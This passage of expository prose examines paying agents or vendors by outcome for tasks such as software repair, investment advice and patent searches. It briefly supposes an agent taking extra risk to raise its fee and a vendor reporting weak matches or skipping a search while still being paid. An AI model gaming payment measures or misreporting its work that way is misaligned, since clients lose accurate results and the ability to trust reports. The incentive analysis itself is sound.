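Payment by outcome works best for the address change, because a program can check it at almost no cost. It works almost as well for software repair if the client also inspects how the agent got its result. For support questions, the client can pay for the estimated total resolved, using a sample of follow-up calls to correct the vendor's count, even if it is unclear whether any particular question was resolved.

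Investment returns are easy to measure, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Suppose an agent's choices beat the market by an average of one percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The client would need about 400 years of results before the average was twice its standard error. A fee based on each year's return would mostly reward luck, and the agent could raise its chance of a large fee by taking more risk.

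The patent search has the opposite problem, because a correct report that no earlier patent exists looks like a careless one. If the vendor earned its fee only for finding a patent, it would have a reason to report weak matches. If it earned the same fee for finding nothing, it could skip the search. The inventor would do better to agree on the databases and search terms beforehand, pay a fixed price for that work, and have an expert repeat a few of the searches. She would be paying for activity, but the vendor couldn't increase its fee by doing more.
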